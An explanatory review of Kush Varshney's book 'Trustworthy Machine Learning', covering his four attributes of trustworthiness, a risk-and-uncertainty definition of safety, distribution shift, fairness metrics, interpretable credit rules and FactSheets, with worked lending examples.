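# Kush Varshney's "Trustworthy Machine Learning" (2022): structure, arguments and reception

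## What is the book, whom is it for, and how is it arranged?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) is a book by Kush R. Varshney about building machine learning systems that deserve trust in lending, hiring, health care and other fields where a bad decision can do serious damage. It runs to 256 pages. Varshney published it himself and gives the electronic version away. He starts from the observation that a model can predict well on average and still be unfair, easy to sabotage, useless once conditions change, or impossible for anyone to check. He sorts what a system needs under four attributes: basic performance, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose. Together they make up its trustworthiness, meaning the properties that make a person or system deserve trust, whether or not anyone actually trusts it. (A bad system can be popular, and a good one can sit unused.)

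Varshney trained as an electrical engineer and has a first degree from Cornell and a doctorate from MIT, according to the biography that accompanies MLOps Community's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), a recorded conversation about the book. He manages a machine learning group at IBM Research and is founding co-director of the company's Science for Social Good programme. ACM ByteCast, an Association for Computing Machinery podcast, also credits him with work on AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in models.

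Varshney's account centres on supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples so that it predicts the labels of new cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, his 2019 essay for the student magazine XRDS, explains the technique with credit scoring. A lender has records of past borrowers, with features such as income, education level and occupation, and a label showing whether each borrower had defaulted three years later. A learning algorithm searches a limited set of functions for the one whose predictions best fit those labels. The lender then applies that function to new applicants.

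The mathematics behind this is short. Call the candidate function h, the features of the i-th borrower xᵢ, the label yᵢ, and let L be a penalty for predicting wrongly. With m past borrowers, the algorithm looks for the h that makes the average penalty as small as possible:

(1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is the formula in the slides for Varshney's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (2022), a talk he gave a few months after the book came out. The set of functions has to be limited because, with few examples, a very flexible function can match the past borrowers closely and still do badly on new ones. The procedure also assumes that past and future borrowers are independent draws from the same probability distribution. That assumption can fail if the lender moves into a new region or the economy changes, even though the formula stays the same.

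### Readers and method

Varshney recommends the book to project managers, data scientists and other practitioners in high-stakes fields who have some patience and "do not shy away from a little math". In 2021 the technical publisher Manning advertised an earlier version, *Trust in Machine Learning*, to a narrower audience of experienced data scientists and machine learning engineers, but later cancelled the edition.

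The draft chapters from that version fit Varshney's description better than Manning's. Chapter 2 asks the reader to imagine being a project manager, and chapter 3 a data scientist. But "a little" understates the mathematics. The section headings of chapter 3 include entropy, Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), mutual information and Bayesian networks. A project manager who has never taken a probability course could follow the stories and the arguments, but would probably have to skip pages.

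Each chapter follows one use case, which Varshney describes as a fictionalized version of a real engagement he has worked on. Manning's draft of chapter 2, *Machine learning lifecycle*, follows m-Udhār Solar, which supplies solar panels to poor villages on a pay-as-you-go basis. The company wants to expand from a few pilot districts to a whole state, which means deciding on 25 times as many applications a day with the same number of loan officers. Someone on its innovation team thinks machine learning may help.

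This is very likely based on a project described in DataKind's *Simpa Networks*, in which Varshney and three other volunteers worked on data from a solar company of that name. DataKind is a charity that lends data scientists to other organisations. Simpa's customers made a small down payment on a solar system, then paid for the energy in advance by mobile phone until they owned the system outright. The company wanted to know whether, as in credit scoring, the payment histories of old customers could predict which new applicants would end up owning their systems.

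In Manning's *Supervised learning*, the draft of chapter 7, a large information technology firm called JCN Corporation is moving into artificial intelligence and cloud computing, and wants to estimate which of its employees have the right skills. The name is another disguise, and a thinner one, because moving each letter back by one gives IBM. The firm's assessors have rated a random subset of employees yes or no on each skill, and those ratings are the labels. The features come from sources such as patents, sales records, internal posts and length of service. The data science team must predict the ratings that the other employees would have received.

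The cases are useful for teaching because a definition of fairness or safety means more to a reader who already knows who is applying for the loan and what happens if the lender refuses. But m-Udhār Solar is fictional, so a reader cannot look up how its lending turned out, and Varshney chooses which complications it faces. The stories therefore illustrate his methods without providing evidence that they work.

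Varshney hopes readers will take away a "thought process". Fiddler AI's *MLOps Community Coffee Sessions*, a summary of a talk about the book, similarly describes trustworthy machine learning as "a way of thinking" that applies from the first specification of the problem onwards. In the draft of chapter 2, before he discusses any algorithm, Varshney has the reader ask whether the problem calls for machine learning at all, which roles the project needs and whose agreement it depends on. The book is not suited to readers who want instructions for a particular software package.

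In the 2022 talk, Varshney distinguishes AI ethics, trustworthy AI and AI governance, which people often treat as the same thing. AI ethics is about deciding what should be done, through principles, norms and laws. Trustworthy AI is the set of techniques for doing it, and AI governance is the set of procedures that keep an organisation doing it. The book is mostly about the techniques, though the questions in chapter 2 about stakeholders and roles also concern governance.

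### Where the four attributes come from

Varshney derives the attributes from what makes people trustworthy. In the slides for *Trustworthy AI* (2021), he asks whether the audience trusts the runner Eliud Kipchoge to run fast. He answers with the word "competent" and the date in October 2019 when Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in under two hours. Competence is a good reason to trust someone with a task, but a fast runner may not be a good person to manage your savings, so a list of what makes people trustworthy has to include more than competence.

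The 2019 essay has a longer list, based on a comparison with the food industry. Varshney writes that in the 1870s food companies were bulking out their products with wood fibre and selling them in dark containers. Henry J. Heinz sold his horseradish and relishes in clear glass. He also developed cleaner ways of preparing food and let the public tour his factory, and his company lobbied for the Pure Food and Drug Act. Customers trusted the products more, and the company prospered as a result.

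Varshney then matches each practice to a counterpart in machine learning. Training data correspond to the ingredients. They can go wrong by accident when the world changes after someone has collected them. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An attacker can also corrupt the training set deliberately by adding a few carefully designed examples. Varshney compares this to the cyanide in Tylenol capsules that killed seven people in Chicago in 1982, after which the maker's share of the painkiller market fell from 35 to 8 percent. Techniques that reweight or discard suspect data correspond to the sanitary kitchen, a model simple enough for a person to follow corresponds to the glass bottle, and a standard fact sheet about the whole system corresponds to the factory tour and the food label. The last element, using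 the technology for social good, corresponds to Heinz's professed wish to spare "mothers, and other women in the household" some labour.

The ketchup comparison works for most of this, and it reminds engineers of a point they can easily miss, that a clear bottle is no help if nobody knows what went on in the factory. It doesn't work for fairness. Distribution shift is a problem because the data no longer reflect the natural state of the world, but Varshney's complaint about fairness is close to the opposite. If judges and hiring managers have been prejudiced, a model will learn their prejudice from data that record their decisions faithfully, so he wants training data to capture "what could be" instead of what is. Somebody has to decide what a fair set of hiring decisions would have looked like, and no test can settle that in the way a chemist can test ketchup for wood fibre.

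The following year, in the conference paper *On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020), Varshney grouped the elements of trust into basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose, and added that the first two are also the properties of a safe system. He put fairness under reliability because, he argues, distribution shift, data poisoning and unfairness can all be treated as mismatched hypothesis testing, a problem from signal processing in which an engineer designs a decision rule for one probability distribution and then has to use it on another. With unfairness, the mismatch is between the distribution that produced the data and the one society would want. Signal processing is the first research interest listed on his CV, Varshney (2026), so it is not surprising that he noticed the common structure. That structure is a real mathematical reason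 for the grouping, though a reader who came to fairness from law or politics might never think to put it under reliability.

To show that his four attributes have precedents, Varshney compares them in a table with five earlier lists. Three are about people and organisations, one by Mishra, one by Maister and colleagues, and one by Sucher and Gupta. The other two are about AI, one by Ashoori and Weisz and one from *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* by Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019). The last row of the table lists the technical topics that Varshney puts under each attribute.

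| List | Basic performance | Reliability | Human interaction | Aligned purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | competent | reliable | open | concerned |
| Maister and colleagues | credibility | reliability | intimacy | low self-orientation |
| Sucher and Gupta | competent | uses fair means | takes responsibility for all its impact | serves others' interests as well as its own |
| Toreini and colleagues | ability | integrity | predictability | benevolence |
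| Ashoori and Weisz | technical competence | reliability | understandability | personal attachment |
| Varshney | accuracy | robustness to distribution shift and to attack; fairness | explainability; communicating uncertainty; transparency; value alignment | social good; empowerment |

### How firm are the four boxes?

Some columns are more convincing than others. Under basic performance, the entries from all five earlier lists mean more or less the same thing. Under aligned purpose, four of the five describe some kind of goodwill towards others. The exception, "personal attachment", seems to be something a user feels about a system, not a property of the system. Three of the five entries under reliability are simply "reliability". The entries under human interaction are openness, intimacy, responsibility, predictability and understandability, which are five different things, and it takes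 some effort to see them as one.

One entry in Varshney's table looks misplaced. The table puts predictability under human interaction and integrity under reliability. Toreini and colleagues start from a well-known model of trust by Mayer and colleagues, which has three parts: ability (skill in a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable). Dietz and Den Hartog later added predictability, which Toreini and colleagues introduce as "Predictability or Reliability", as if the two words were interchangeable. They say it strengthens the impression of the other three qualities, and they connect it with trust that lasts over time.

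Varshney's placement of integrity has some support, because integrity is close to Sucher and Gupta's "fair means" and he puts fairness in the same column. One could also link predictability to understandability by saying that a person who understands a model can predict what it will do, but Toreini and colleagues don't make that argument. Swapping the two entries would fit their text better. Predictability would then be in the same column as reliability, where their own wording puts it. Integrity, in the sense of keeping to principles the other person accepts, would be in the same column as value alignment, in which people convey to a machine what they want from it so that it behaves accordingly. But the swap would separate integrity from fairness, so both arrangements have a drawback.

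Other researchers group the attributes differently. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) uses the same three-part model of trust, but counts consistent performance across demographic groups and robustness to shifted or poisoned data as kinds of ability, which combines Varshney's first two attributes into one. The number of attributes also varies. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the US standards institute NIST identifies seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, while a framework called TrustLLM has eight dimensions, including truthfulness, privacy and machine ethics. Varshney's own labels have changed too. Manning's 2021 announcement uses "openness" for what he otherwise calls human interaction, and "selflessness" for aligned purpose.

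The table shows that the lists are similar, but not that trustworthiness has exactly four parts, because Varshney made the rows line up by choosing where to put each entry. This rarely matters in practice. A bank that tests its model for fairness will run the same tests whichever heading they come under. It would matter to someone who scored systems on each attribute and compared the scores, because a fairness problem would lower the reliability score under Varshney's scheme and the ability score under the other. The four categories are a useful reminder of what to check, though human interaction is the most tentative of them.

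### The order of the chapters

The draft chapters that Manning put online show how the arrangement follows from this. Varshney begins with the life of a project, which Chapter 2 divides into six steps: specifying the problem, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation, and deployment with monitoring. Chapter 3, titled *Safety* in the Manning draft, stays with the first step. A data scientist at the peer-to-peer lender ThriveGuild has to work out with colleagues what safety would mean for a system that approves borrowers. Varshney defines safety in terms of harm and two kinds of uncertainty.

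Chapter 4, Manning's *Data modalities, sources and biases*, is about understanding the data. In its example, a charity called Unconditionally gives cash to poor households in East Africa and wants to find the poorest. It could use satellite images, census tables, household surveys, mobile phone records or social media posts, but each source leaves some people out or measures something slightly different from poverty. This chapter comes before the one on learning algorithms, which is unusual for a machine learning textbook and fits Varshney's view that trustworthiness has to be planned from the beginning.

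The chapters then follow the four attributes. Chapter 7, on supervised learning, belongs to basic performance, and its first section is titled "Domains of competence", echoing the word Varshney used for Kipchoge. Chapter 9, Manning's *Distribution shift*, belongs to reliability. Its example is Wavetel, a fictional Indian mobile operator that has expanded into several African countries and offers credit there through partner banks. A model trained on one set of borrowers may now be used to assess another.

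Manning's list of what readers of *Trust in Machine Learning* would learn gives the order of the later topics: security against attacks, interpretability and transparency, aligning machine learning with one's values, and finally harmful uses of AI, inclusive development and social good. The subtitle on the cover of the 2022 book follows nearly the same order. It lists systems that are accurate (basic performance), fair and robust (reliability), explainable and transparent (human interaction), and inclusive, empowering and beneficial (aligned purpose).

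Aligned purpose covers what the system is for and whom it empowers. Readers who know the phrase "AI alignment" would expect to find value alignment there too, but Varshney puts it under human interaction, next to explanation, because he thinks of it as communication. Explanations carry information from the machine to the person, while value alignment carries the person's wishes to the machine.

A diagram from the book, which Varshney reproduced in his 2022 talk, ties the project and the attributes together. He draws a chain of six "spaces" with a step between each and the next, and marks what can go wrong at every step. A lender's data can serve as an example:

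- The lender cares about something it cannot observe directly, such as whether a person is able and willing to repay. Measurement turns this into observable facts like past defaults, and social bias can distort it, for instance if some groups were only ever offered loans on bad terms.
- Sampling turns the observable facts into a raw data set. The sample may represent some people poorly, or may be out of date.
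- Preparation turns raw data into a clean table. Careless handling can introduce new biases at this point, and an attacker can poison the data.
- Modelling turns the table into predictions. The function may fit the examples too loosely or too closely, or the algorithm may have been looking among the wrong sort of functions.
- Communication turns a prediction into what the loan officer takes it to mean, and here the officer's own cognitive biases come in.

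Average accuracy on held-out records mostly tests the modelling step. If the records are skewed, the test records are usually skewed in the same way, so the score can still be excellent. The score also doesn't measure whether the loan officer misreads a good prediction.

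## Why does the book say accuracy is not enough?

Varshney's description of the book begins with the words "Accuracy is not enough." He still considers accuracy important, since it makes up his first attribute, basic performance, but a good average can hide serious harm to a few people. Varshney counts basic performance and reliability together as the properties of a safe system, so his argument depends on how he defines safety.

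### A definition of safety

Varshney wanted a definition of safety that would work in any field. Rules against lead paint in toys or very sharp bends in roads don't help with a lending model. He took a general definition from a 2012 work by Möller, applied it to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), and developed it with Alemzadeh in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016).

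Every outcome of a system has a cost, which society can measure. An unwanted outcome is a harm if its cost passes some threshold. In *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, a talk to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Varshney gives a bad film recommendation as an example of an outcome below the threshold.

Risk is the expected cost of harm. To calculate it, you need to know how likely each outcome is, but not which one will happen. If wrongly refusing a loan costs a family $2,000 and happens to 3 in 100 applicants, the risk is $60 per applicant.

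With epistemic uncertainty, you don't know the probabilities either, so you can't calculate an expected cost. More information would help in principle but may be impractical to collect. Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events, or, as he puts it in the talk, "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms".

The draft chapter that Manning put online words the definition of safety differently, as minimizing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when you know the probabilities, as with a fair die. Taken literally, this definition is worse. If a lender refused every applicant from one village, there would be no uncertainty about the outcome for them, but that would not be safe. The draft mentions aleatoric uncertainty and risk together, so Varshney probably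 has the same idea in mind as before, but the older wording expresses it better.

### What the average leaves out

When a lender trains a model, it minimizes the average penalty over its past borrowers. What it really wants to keep small is the average over all the borrowers it might meet:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∬ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

X and Y are the features and label of a borrower the lender hasn't seen yet, L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the density f describes how common each combination of features and label is. Statisticians call R(h) the risk of the model h. Nobody knows f, so the lender estimates R(h) with the average penalty over a sample, which converges on R(h) as the sample grows. Machine learning is therefore already a way of minimizing risk, but Varshney objects that it does nothing about epistemic uncertainty.

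One reason is that if the past borrowers came from some other distribution g, the sample average converges on the expected penalty under g. Collecting more of the same data only gives the lender a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Even a sample from the right distribution may include very few people of a certain kind. Suppose one applicant in a thousand is a widow who runs a farm alone. A data set of 5,000 borrowers would include about five such widows, and a model that got all applicants like them wrong would lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. For people like this, Varshney says in the talk, the algorithm "just has to fill in things there without any information".

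Varshney adds two more worries. A good average is reassuring if you make millions of predictions, but an organisation that makes only a handful can't count on its results matching that average. The usual penalty for an error also depends only on the label, so a spam filter gets the same penalty for losing an urgent message from your boss as for losing an email you would never have read.

Varshney's claim that accuracy is not enough applies when mistakes are serious and developers don't fully know where their data came from. He contrasts "decision sciences", such as medical diagnosis, prison sentencing and loan approval, with "data products", such as a web portal choosing which news story to show you. In the decision sciences, mistakes seriously harm people, the data may be unrepresentative, and there are few predictions. Data products usually have huge data sets, and a mistake only lowers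 the quality of the service, so their developers can concentrate on minimizing risk in the ordinary way.

### One mismatch, three problems

In a 2020 conference paper, Varshney used mismatched hypothesis testing to bring distribution shift, data poisoning and unfairness under one theory. Suppose a lender must choose between two hypotheses, "this applicant will repay" and "this applicant will default". Let p₁(x) be how often people who repay have the features x, and p₀(x) how often people who default do. The best possible rule approves the loan if the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is above a cut-off, which depends on how common defaults are and how much each kind of mistake costs. The test is mismatched if the lender computes the ratio from different distributions, q₁ and q₀. The rule still produces an answer for every applicant, and nothing in the answer shows that the rule is not the best one. Engineers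 in signal processing have results on how much performance suffers from such a mismatch, and Varshney hopes to apply them to machine learning.

Distribution shift fits this description most easily. Manning's draft chapter on it deals with three main kinds, which can be illustrated (with invented details) by Wavetel, the fictional Indian phone company offering credit in Africa:

- In covariate shift, the distribution of the features, p(x), changes, but p(y | x), the chance of each label for someone with given features, doesn't. Wavetel's new market has more farmers, but a farmer with a given record is as likely to repay as before.
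- In prior probability shift, the distribution of the labels, p(y), changes, while people with the same label look much as they did. A recession doubles the number of defaults, but defaulters have the same sort of records as earlier defaulters.
- In concept drift, p(y | x) itself changes. Buying phone credit in tiny amounts was a sign of money trouble in India, but in the new market nearly everybody does it.

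The XRDS essay lists a fourth kind, confounding shift, in which the change is in another variable that influences both features and labels. For instance, a good harvest might affect both how much people phone and whether they repay their loans.

Wavetel could detect covariate shift in its first week by comparing new applications with old ones, but it could detect concept drift only from repayments. If the label is whether a borrower has defaulted after three years, as in Varshney's own credit example, the company might lend on a false assumption for most of those three years.

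The remedies differ too. For covariate shift, Sebastian Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes importance weighting, which multiplies each old case by p_new(x)/p_old(x) so that cases resembling the new ones count more. If a tenth of the old borrowers were farmers and half of the new ones are, each old farmer's record counts five times and every other old record counts a little over half. If none of the old borrowers were farmers, there are no farmers' records to weight. Weighting by features does not work for concept drift, because the old labels are no longer a guide to the new ones.

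Attacks are also a mismatch, but a deliberate one. Manning's *Adversarial robustness*, the draft of chapter 11, is about HireRing, a fictional company whose models rank job applicants. An attacker might just want to make the rankings worse. A cleverer one might want to push a few chosen people to the top and leave everyone else's position alone, which would hardly change average accuracy.

The chapter covers both poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and evasion, where the attacker disguises the input to a finished model. Of the two, the 2020 paper names only poisoning as a case of mismatch, and it fits well. Evasion fits less well because, although the inputs differ from the training data, the attacker chooses them after studying the model and can choose again when the model changes, so there is no fixed distribution to adapt to.

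Other researchers have since looked for similar connections. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety goals, and finds that some methods designed for one can be adapted for the other. This supports Varshney's hunch that the common structure is useful, though a set of specific matches does not amount to a single theory.

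### Where the mismatch gets in

In the book's diagram of the six spaces, Varshney also labels each step with what a bias there would threaten, using some terms from social science. For example, social bias in measurement threatens construct validity, the extent to which an organisation's data measure what it cares about.

Sospital, the fictional health insurer in Manning's *Fairness*, wants to identify which members need extra help managing an illness. It can't observe need, so it might use records of who received extra care in the past. But a patient who can't get time off to see a doctor will rarely appear in those records, however ill she is. Varshney (2020), in the slides for his talk *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same outcome, care management by health plans, as an example of how the choice of what to predict can introduce bias.

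Representation bias and temporal bias in the sample threaten external validity, which is whether findings from the sample hold outside it. Bad data preparation threatens internal validity, making even conclusions about the sample unreliable.

The 2020 version of the diagram ended with the prepared data, and Varshney had added the modelling and communication steps by 2022. The mismatch argument is mainly about the stages in the 2020 version, which come before any learning algorithm runs.

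### Training for the worst case

If you know what the desired data look like, you can try to adapt to them. When you don't, which is often, the XRDS essay suggests choosing the model whose lowest accuracy across several possible distributions is highest, instead of the one with the highest average accuracy on the data you have.

In an invented example, model A is right for 95 percent of one group of applicants and 60 percent of another, while model B is right for 88 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second.

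| Mix of the two groups | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| 50/50 | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| 0/100 | 60.0% | 80.0% |

A lender whose past applicants were split 90/10 would choose A, but B would be more accurate if the lender expanded into an area where the split was 50/50. A is more accurate only when the larger group makes up more than about 74 percent of applicants. If the lender doesn't know what mix to expect, the worst case for either model is that everyone comes from the second group, where B is 20 points more accurate.

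The same example shows why Varshney puts fairness and distribution shift together. Somebody worried about fairness would object to model A even if the mix stayed at 90/10, because it gets two out of five people in the smaller group wrong. Somebody worried only about shift would also reject model A, though not out of concern for the groups themselves.

If the mix does stay at 90/10, though, the lender has given up 4.3 points of accuracy to guard against a change that never happened. The choice between A and B also depends on which possible mixes the lender considers. If it were sure the larger group's share would never fall below 80 percent, A's worst case would be 88 percent and B's 86.4, so it would go back to A. And if one group's behaviour is hard to predict, training for the worst case can mean giving up accuracy elsewhere for very little gain. For this reason it can make more sense to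 measure how far a model falls short of the best achievable result in each case, and Varshney mentions versions of robust training that do so.

A Bayesian would object to the whole approach because they see no sharp line between risk and epistemic uncertainty. On this view, if you don't know the mix, you should assign probabilities to the possible mixes and average over them. In the example, if the mix could be either 90/10 or 50/50, a Bayesian would pick B only if the chance of 50/50 is above about 40 percent, while someone guarding against the worst case would pick B however small that chance is.

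Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists think this way, but he follows Möller in keeping the distinction. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, also want a clear analysis of uncertainty alongside risk. The distinction seems worth keeping for a lender entering a country it knows nothing about, because any probability it wrote down would be a guess, and the model would depend on that guess. But the Bayesian has a point about far-fetched possibilities. Nobody trains a credit model to do well under every imaginable distribution, and deciding which ones to leave out is already a rough judgement of probability.

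### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney and Alemzadeh match several methods, including worst-case training, to four categories of ways engineers already make things safe. The following examples are from Varshney's talks.

| Strategy | In engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | filling a blimp with helium instead of hydrogen | models that a person can follow; models based on causes instead of correlations |
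| Safety margin | making a boiler wall thicker than it needs to be | worst-case training; keeping attendance at a venue below capacity because the crowd count is uncertain |
| Safe fail | a switch that stops the train if the driver lets go | passing a case to a person when the model is unsure |
| Procedural safeguard | audits, training and posted warnings | open data, FactSheets, interfaces that warn the user |

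In the talk, Varshney accepts that a safer design may be less accurate. Requiring a model that people can understand rules out many other models, one of which might have scored higher. He thinks the understandable model can still be safer, because people can inspect it for mistakes that would never show up in testing.

Safe fail is harder to achieve in machine learning than the train example suggests. One of Varshney's cases is a skin diagnosis system that leaves the decision to a dermatologist when its confidence is low. But a model calculates its confidence from its training data, so after a distribution shift it may be confidently wrong. His partial answer is to also call in a person when a case falls where there were few training examples, whatever the model's confidence. That would catch the widow with the farm, but not concept drift, where the correct answer for familiar-looking cases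 has changed.

The safe state is also less clear in lending. A train is safe when it stops, but a lender that stops deciding leaves somebody without a loan. If it sends the difficult cases to a loan officer, they go back to the kind of human judgement that may have biased the records.

Varshney and Alemzadeh treat fairness as a safety margin in this scheme. They cite the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. An employer that hires half the applicants from one group should hire at least 40 percent of those from the other. A boiler maker creates a safety margin by building something stronger than the job requires. The four-fifths rule is closer to a tolerance, because it lets an employer fall short of equal treatment by up to a fifth.

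### Who sets the threshold, and who decides what is fair?

The definition of safety needs a threshold for harm, which Varshney says society sets. He describes designing the loss function (the L in the formula) as "eliciting the values of society", which is difficult and depends on the context.

This is reasonable up to a point, and the obvious alternative has the same problem. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, but somebody has to decide what is unacceptable too. "Society" doesn't take part when a lender chooses its loss function, and the lender and the applicant may disagree about how much harm a wrongful refusal does. In the 2020 slides, Varshney makes the more practical suggestion of asking at the start whether the project will cause any injustice and taking advice from "a panel of diverse voices", though he doesn't say there what to do if the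 panel disagrees.

A threshold can also miss harm that builds up. One badly chosen news story does a reader very little damage, but a web portal chooses stories for millions of people every day, and comparing each choice with the threshold separately never reveals the total harm. Varshney's view that such products are not a safety issue therefore seems too quick.

Fairness is the hardest part of the argument to accept, because unfairness only sometimes comes from errors in the data. *Label Bias, Label Shift* describes one such case, in which the data wrongly record some positive examples from a disadvantaged group as negative. At Sospital, these would be ill patients marked as not needing help. A model that classified them correctly would have a lower measured accuracy, because its predictions would disagree with the records. This fits the paper's remark that the often-cited trade-off between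 fairness and accuracy may disappear.

Now suppose the records are right, and people from one district really do default more often because for decades the government built no schools or roads there. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the lender owes those applicants the same terms as everyone else. Varshney can say that the desired data are those of a world where the district makes no difference, and formally this works, since you can restate any view about fairness as a wish for different data. But while correcting Sospital's labels improves its predictions of who is ill, training on such data would make the lender's predictions worse. The lender would underestimate how many of its borrowers will default this year, and some of them would end up with debts they can't pay.

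Varshney recognizes that there is a choice to make, and the draft of the Manning chapter on fairness has a section on choosing between statistical parity difference and average odds difference. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that gets the benefit. Average odds compares how often the model is right and wrong about each group. If the records show that 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another need extra care, a perfect predictor would satisfy average odds but fail statistical parity. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether you believe the 10 percent figure, and the diagram helps here because it draws attention to how the company measured need. In the lending case, a satisfactory answer to the same question could still leave you no closer to agreement.

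In *AI Fairness*, a short book for practitioners, Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) say that fairness is difficult to define for a given field and "is not something that data scientists should be tackling alone". They are probably right, but this means the mismatch theory can help a lender only after other people have settled how to define fairness.

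## How does the book treat explanation, values and purpose?

Human interaction, the third attribute, goes both ways, from machine to person and from person to machine. In his 2022 talk, Varshney cites the book for the view that this interaction is "mainly a communication problem". The human side limits the speed of that communication. In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) note that computers can communicate at billions of bits per second and people at only hundreds.

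### Rules a loan officer can read

The XRDS essay prefers interpretable models, whose working a person can follow directly, to post-hoc explanations, which somebody produces for an opaque model after training it. An example in Varshney's 2022 talk comes from home equity loans, and won first place in a contest on explainable machine learning run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The model counts an applicant as a good risk if either of these conditions holds:

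- She has at least 23 satisfactory accounts and an external risk score of at least 70, and is using no more than 63 percent of her revolving credit.
- She has at most 22 satisfactory accounts and a score of at least 76, and is using no more than 78 percent.

That is the whole model, so a loan officer can apply it by hand and find fault with it. An applicant with a score of 80 who is using 70 percent of her credit passes under the second condition if she has 20 satisfactory accounts. If she has 25, she fails both conditions, so a longer good record counts against her. There may be a reason for this in the data, or it may be a quirk of the sample, but either way somebody can notice it before the lender refuses anyone. The essay adds that readers of such a model can spot open discrimination or a backdoor that an attacker has planted.

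Finding a short rule that fits the data well is a hard computational problem. Varshney and his colleague Malioutov borrowed a method from blood testing. If army doctors mix blood from several recruits and the mixture tests positive, at least one of the recruits is ill, and with well-chosen mixtures a few tests are enough to find out who. In rule learning, each possible condition, such as "at least 23 satisfactory accounts", takes the place of a recruit. Each past borrower is a mixture of the conditions that are true of them, and a positive label is a positive test. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if condition j is true of borrower i, and wⱼ be 1 if the rule includes condition j. The algorithm looks for a small set of conditions such that, for as many borrowers as possible,

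yᵢ = (aᵢ₁ AND w₁) OR (aᵢ₂ AND w₂) OR … OR (aᵢₙ AND wₙ)

A common kind of post-hoc explanation fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on inputs close to one applicant's. In the essay, Varshney objects that the opaque model still makes the decision, and that the explanation sometimes disagrees with it. They disagree most often where the opaque model isn't robust. If small changes in an applicant's income flip the decision back and forth, a simple model can't reproduce those changes, so the explanation fails in the cases where applicants most need one.

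The essay also claims that interpretable models tend to be as accurate as opaque ones if the features describe the task well. That condition is important because credit records come as meaningful features, but a chest X-ray comes as pixels, and nobody can write a short rule about pixels. One of the essay's own examples is a diagnostic model that gave weight to text printed on the X-ray instead of the patient's anatomy. Post-hoc analysis may be the only practical way to discover such a fault, even though it can't show that no other faults remain.

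### Deciding together

Varshney and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the accuracy that matters is that of the person and the model together. This is their reply to people who argue that only a model's accuracy matters, whether or not anyone can understand it.

Suppose a machine judges 75 percent of loan applications correctly and a loan officer judges 70 percent correctly. They use independent evidence, and good and bad applicants are equally common. If the machine gives only a yes or no, the officer should always follow it, because it is more likely to be right when they disagree. Her evidence then has no effect on the decision, and the pair is right 75 percent of the time.

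Suppose the machine also labels each answer "strong" or "weak". Half its answers are strong, and 90 percent of those are right. The other half are weak, and 60 percent of those are right. The machine is no more accurate than before, but the officer can now follow its strong answers and use her own judgement when an answer is weak. Together they are right in 90 percent of the first half and 70 percent of the second, or 80 percent overall.

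The 2018 theorem is a general version of this. The machine sorts its evidence into k levels and passes on only the level. Two levels represent an opaque model and more than two an interpretable one. Let pⱼ be the probability that the machine reports level j when the true answer is yes, and qⱼ the probability when it is no. The usefulness of the machine's report is its Chernoff information:

C = −log min Σⱼ pⱼ^(1−λ) qⱼ^λ, with the minimum taken over λ between 0 and 1

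C is larger when the two sets of probabilities are further apart. Merging two levels loses the difference between them, so C goes down. In the example, the labels raise the machine's C from about 0.14 to 0.24. C matters because, if independent evidence keeps arriving, the error of the best decision rule shrinks roughly like e^(−nC) after n rounds.

The paper concludes that the pair makes fewer errors when the machine reports more levels. For a single decision, though, extra levels help only if they sometimes change what the person should do. If the strong answers were right 78 percent of the time and the weak ones 72 percent, both would still beat the officer's 70 percent, so she should follow the machine every time. The pair would then be right 75 percent of the time with or without the labels.

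Varshney and his co-authors state several limits. They assume that the person and the machine have independent evidence once you know the true answer, although in practice both may use the same file. They also assume unlimited data, which makes every kind of model equally accurate, so their analysis doesn't address the usual worry that interpretable models are less accurate. They don't claim that more levels are always better, since people can take in only so much. A confidence score from an opaque model, sorted into a few levels, would satisfy the theorem as well as a readable set of rules.

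The last of these most weakens the case against opaque models. The theorem is an argument for stating uncertainty, and the case for readable rules still depends on being able to inspect them. The theorem also assumes a person who weighs the evidence perfectly, whereas the book's diagram shows cognitive bias entering at exactly this step. An officer who trusts weak answers as much as strong ones gets no benefit from the labels.

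### A label for the whole service

A readable rule doesn't tell a bank where the training data came from or how the supplier tested the model. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, a paper Varshney co-wrote, propose a standard document for this purpose. A FactSheet reports:

- what the service is for, and any ethical concerns about its use;
- which algorithms and data sets the supplier used, and whether anyone checked the data for bias;
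- how the supplier tested the service, with results for different groups of people;
- how well it should perform on data from a different distribution, and whether it resists attacks;
- when the supplier last updated the models.

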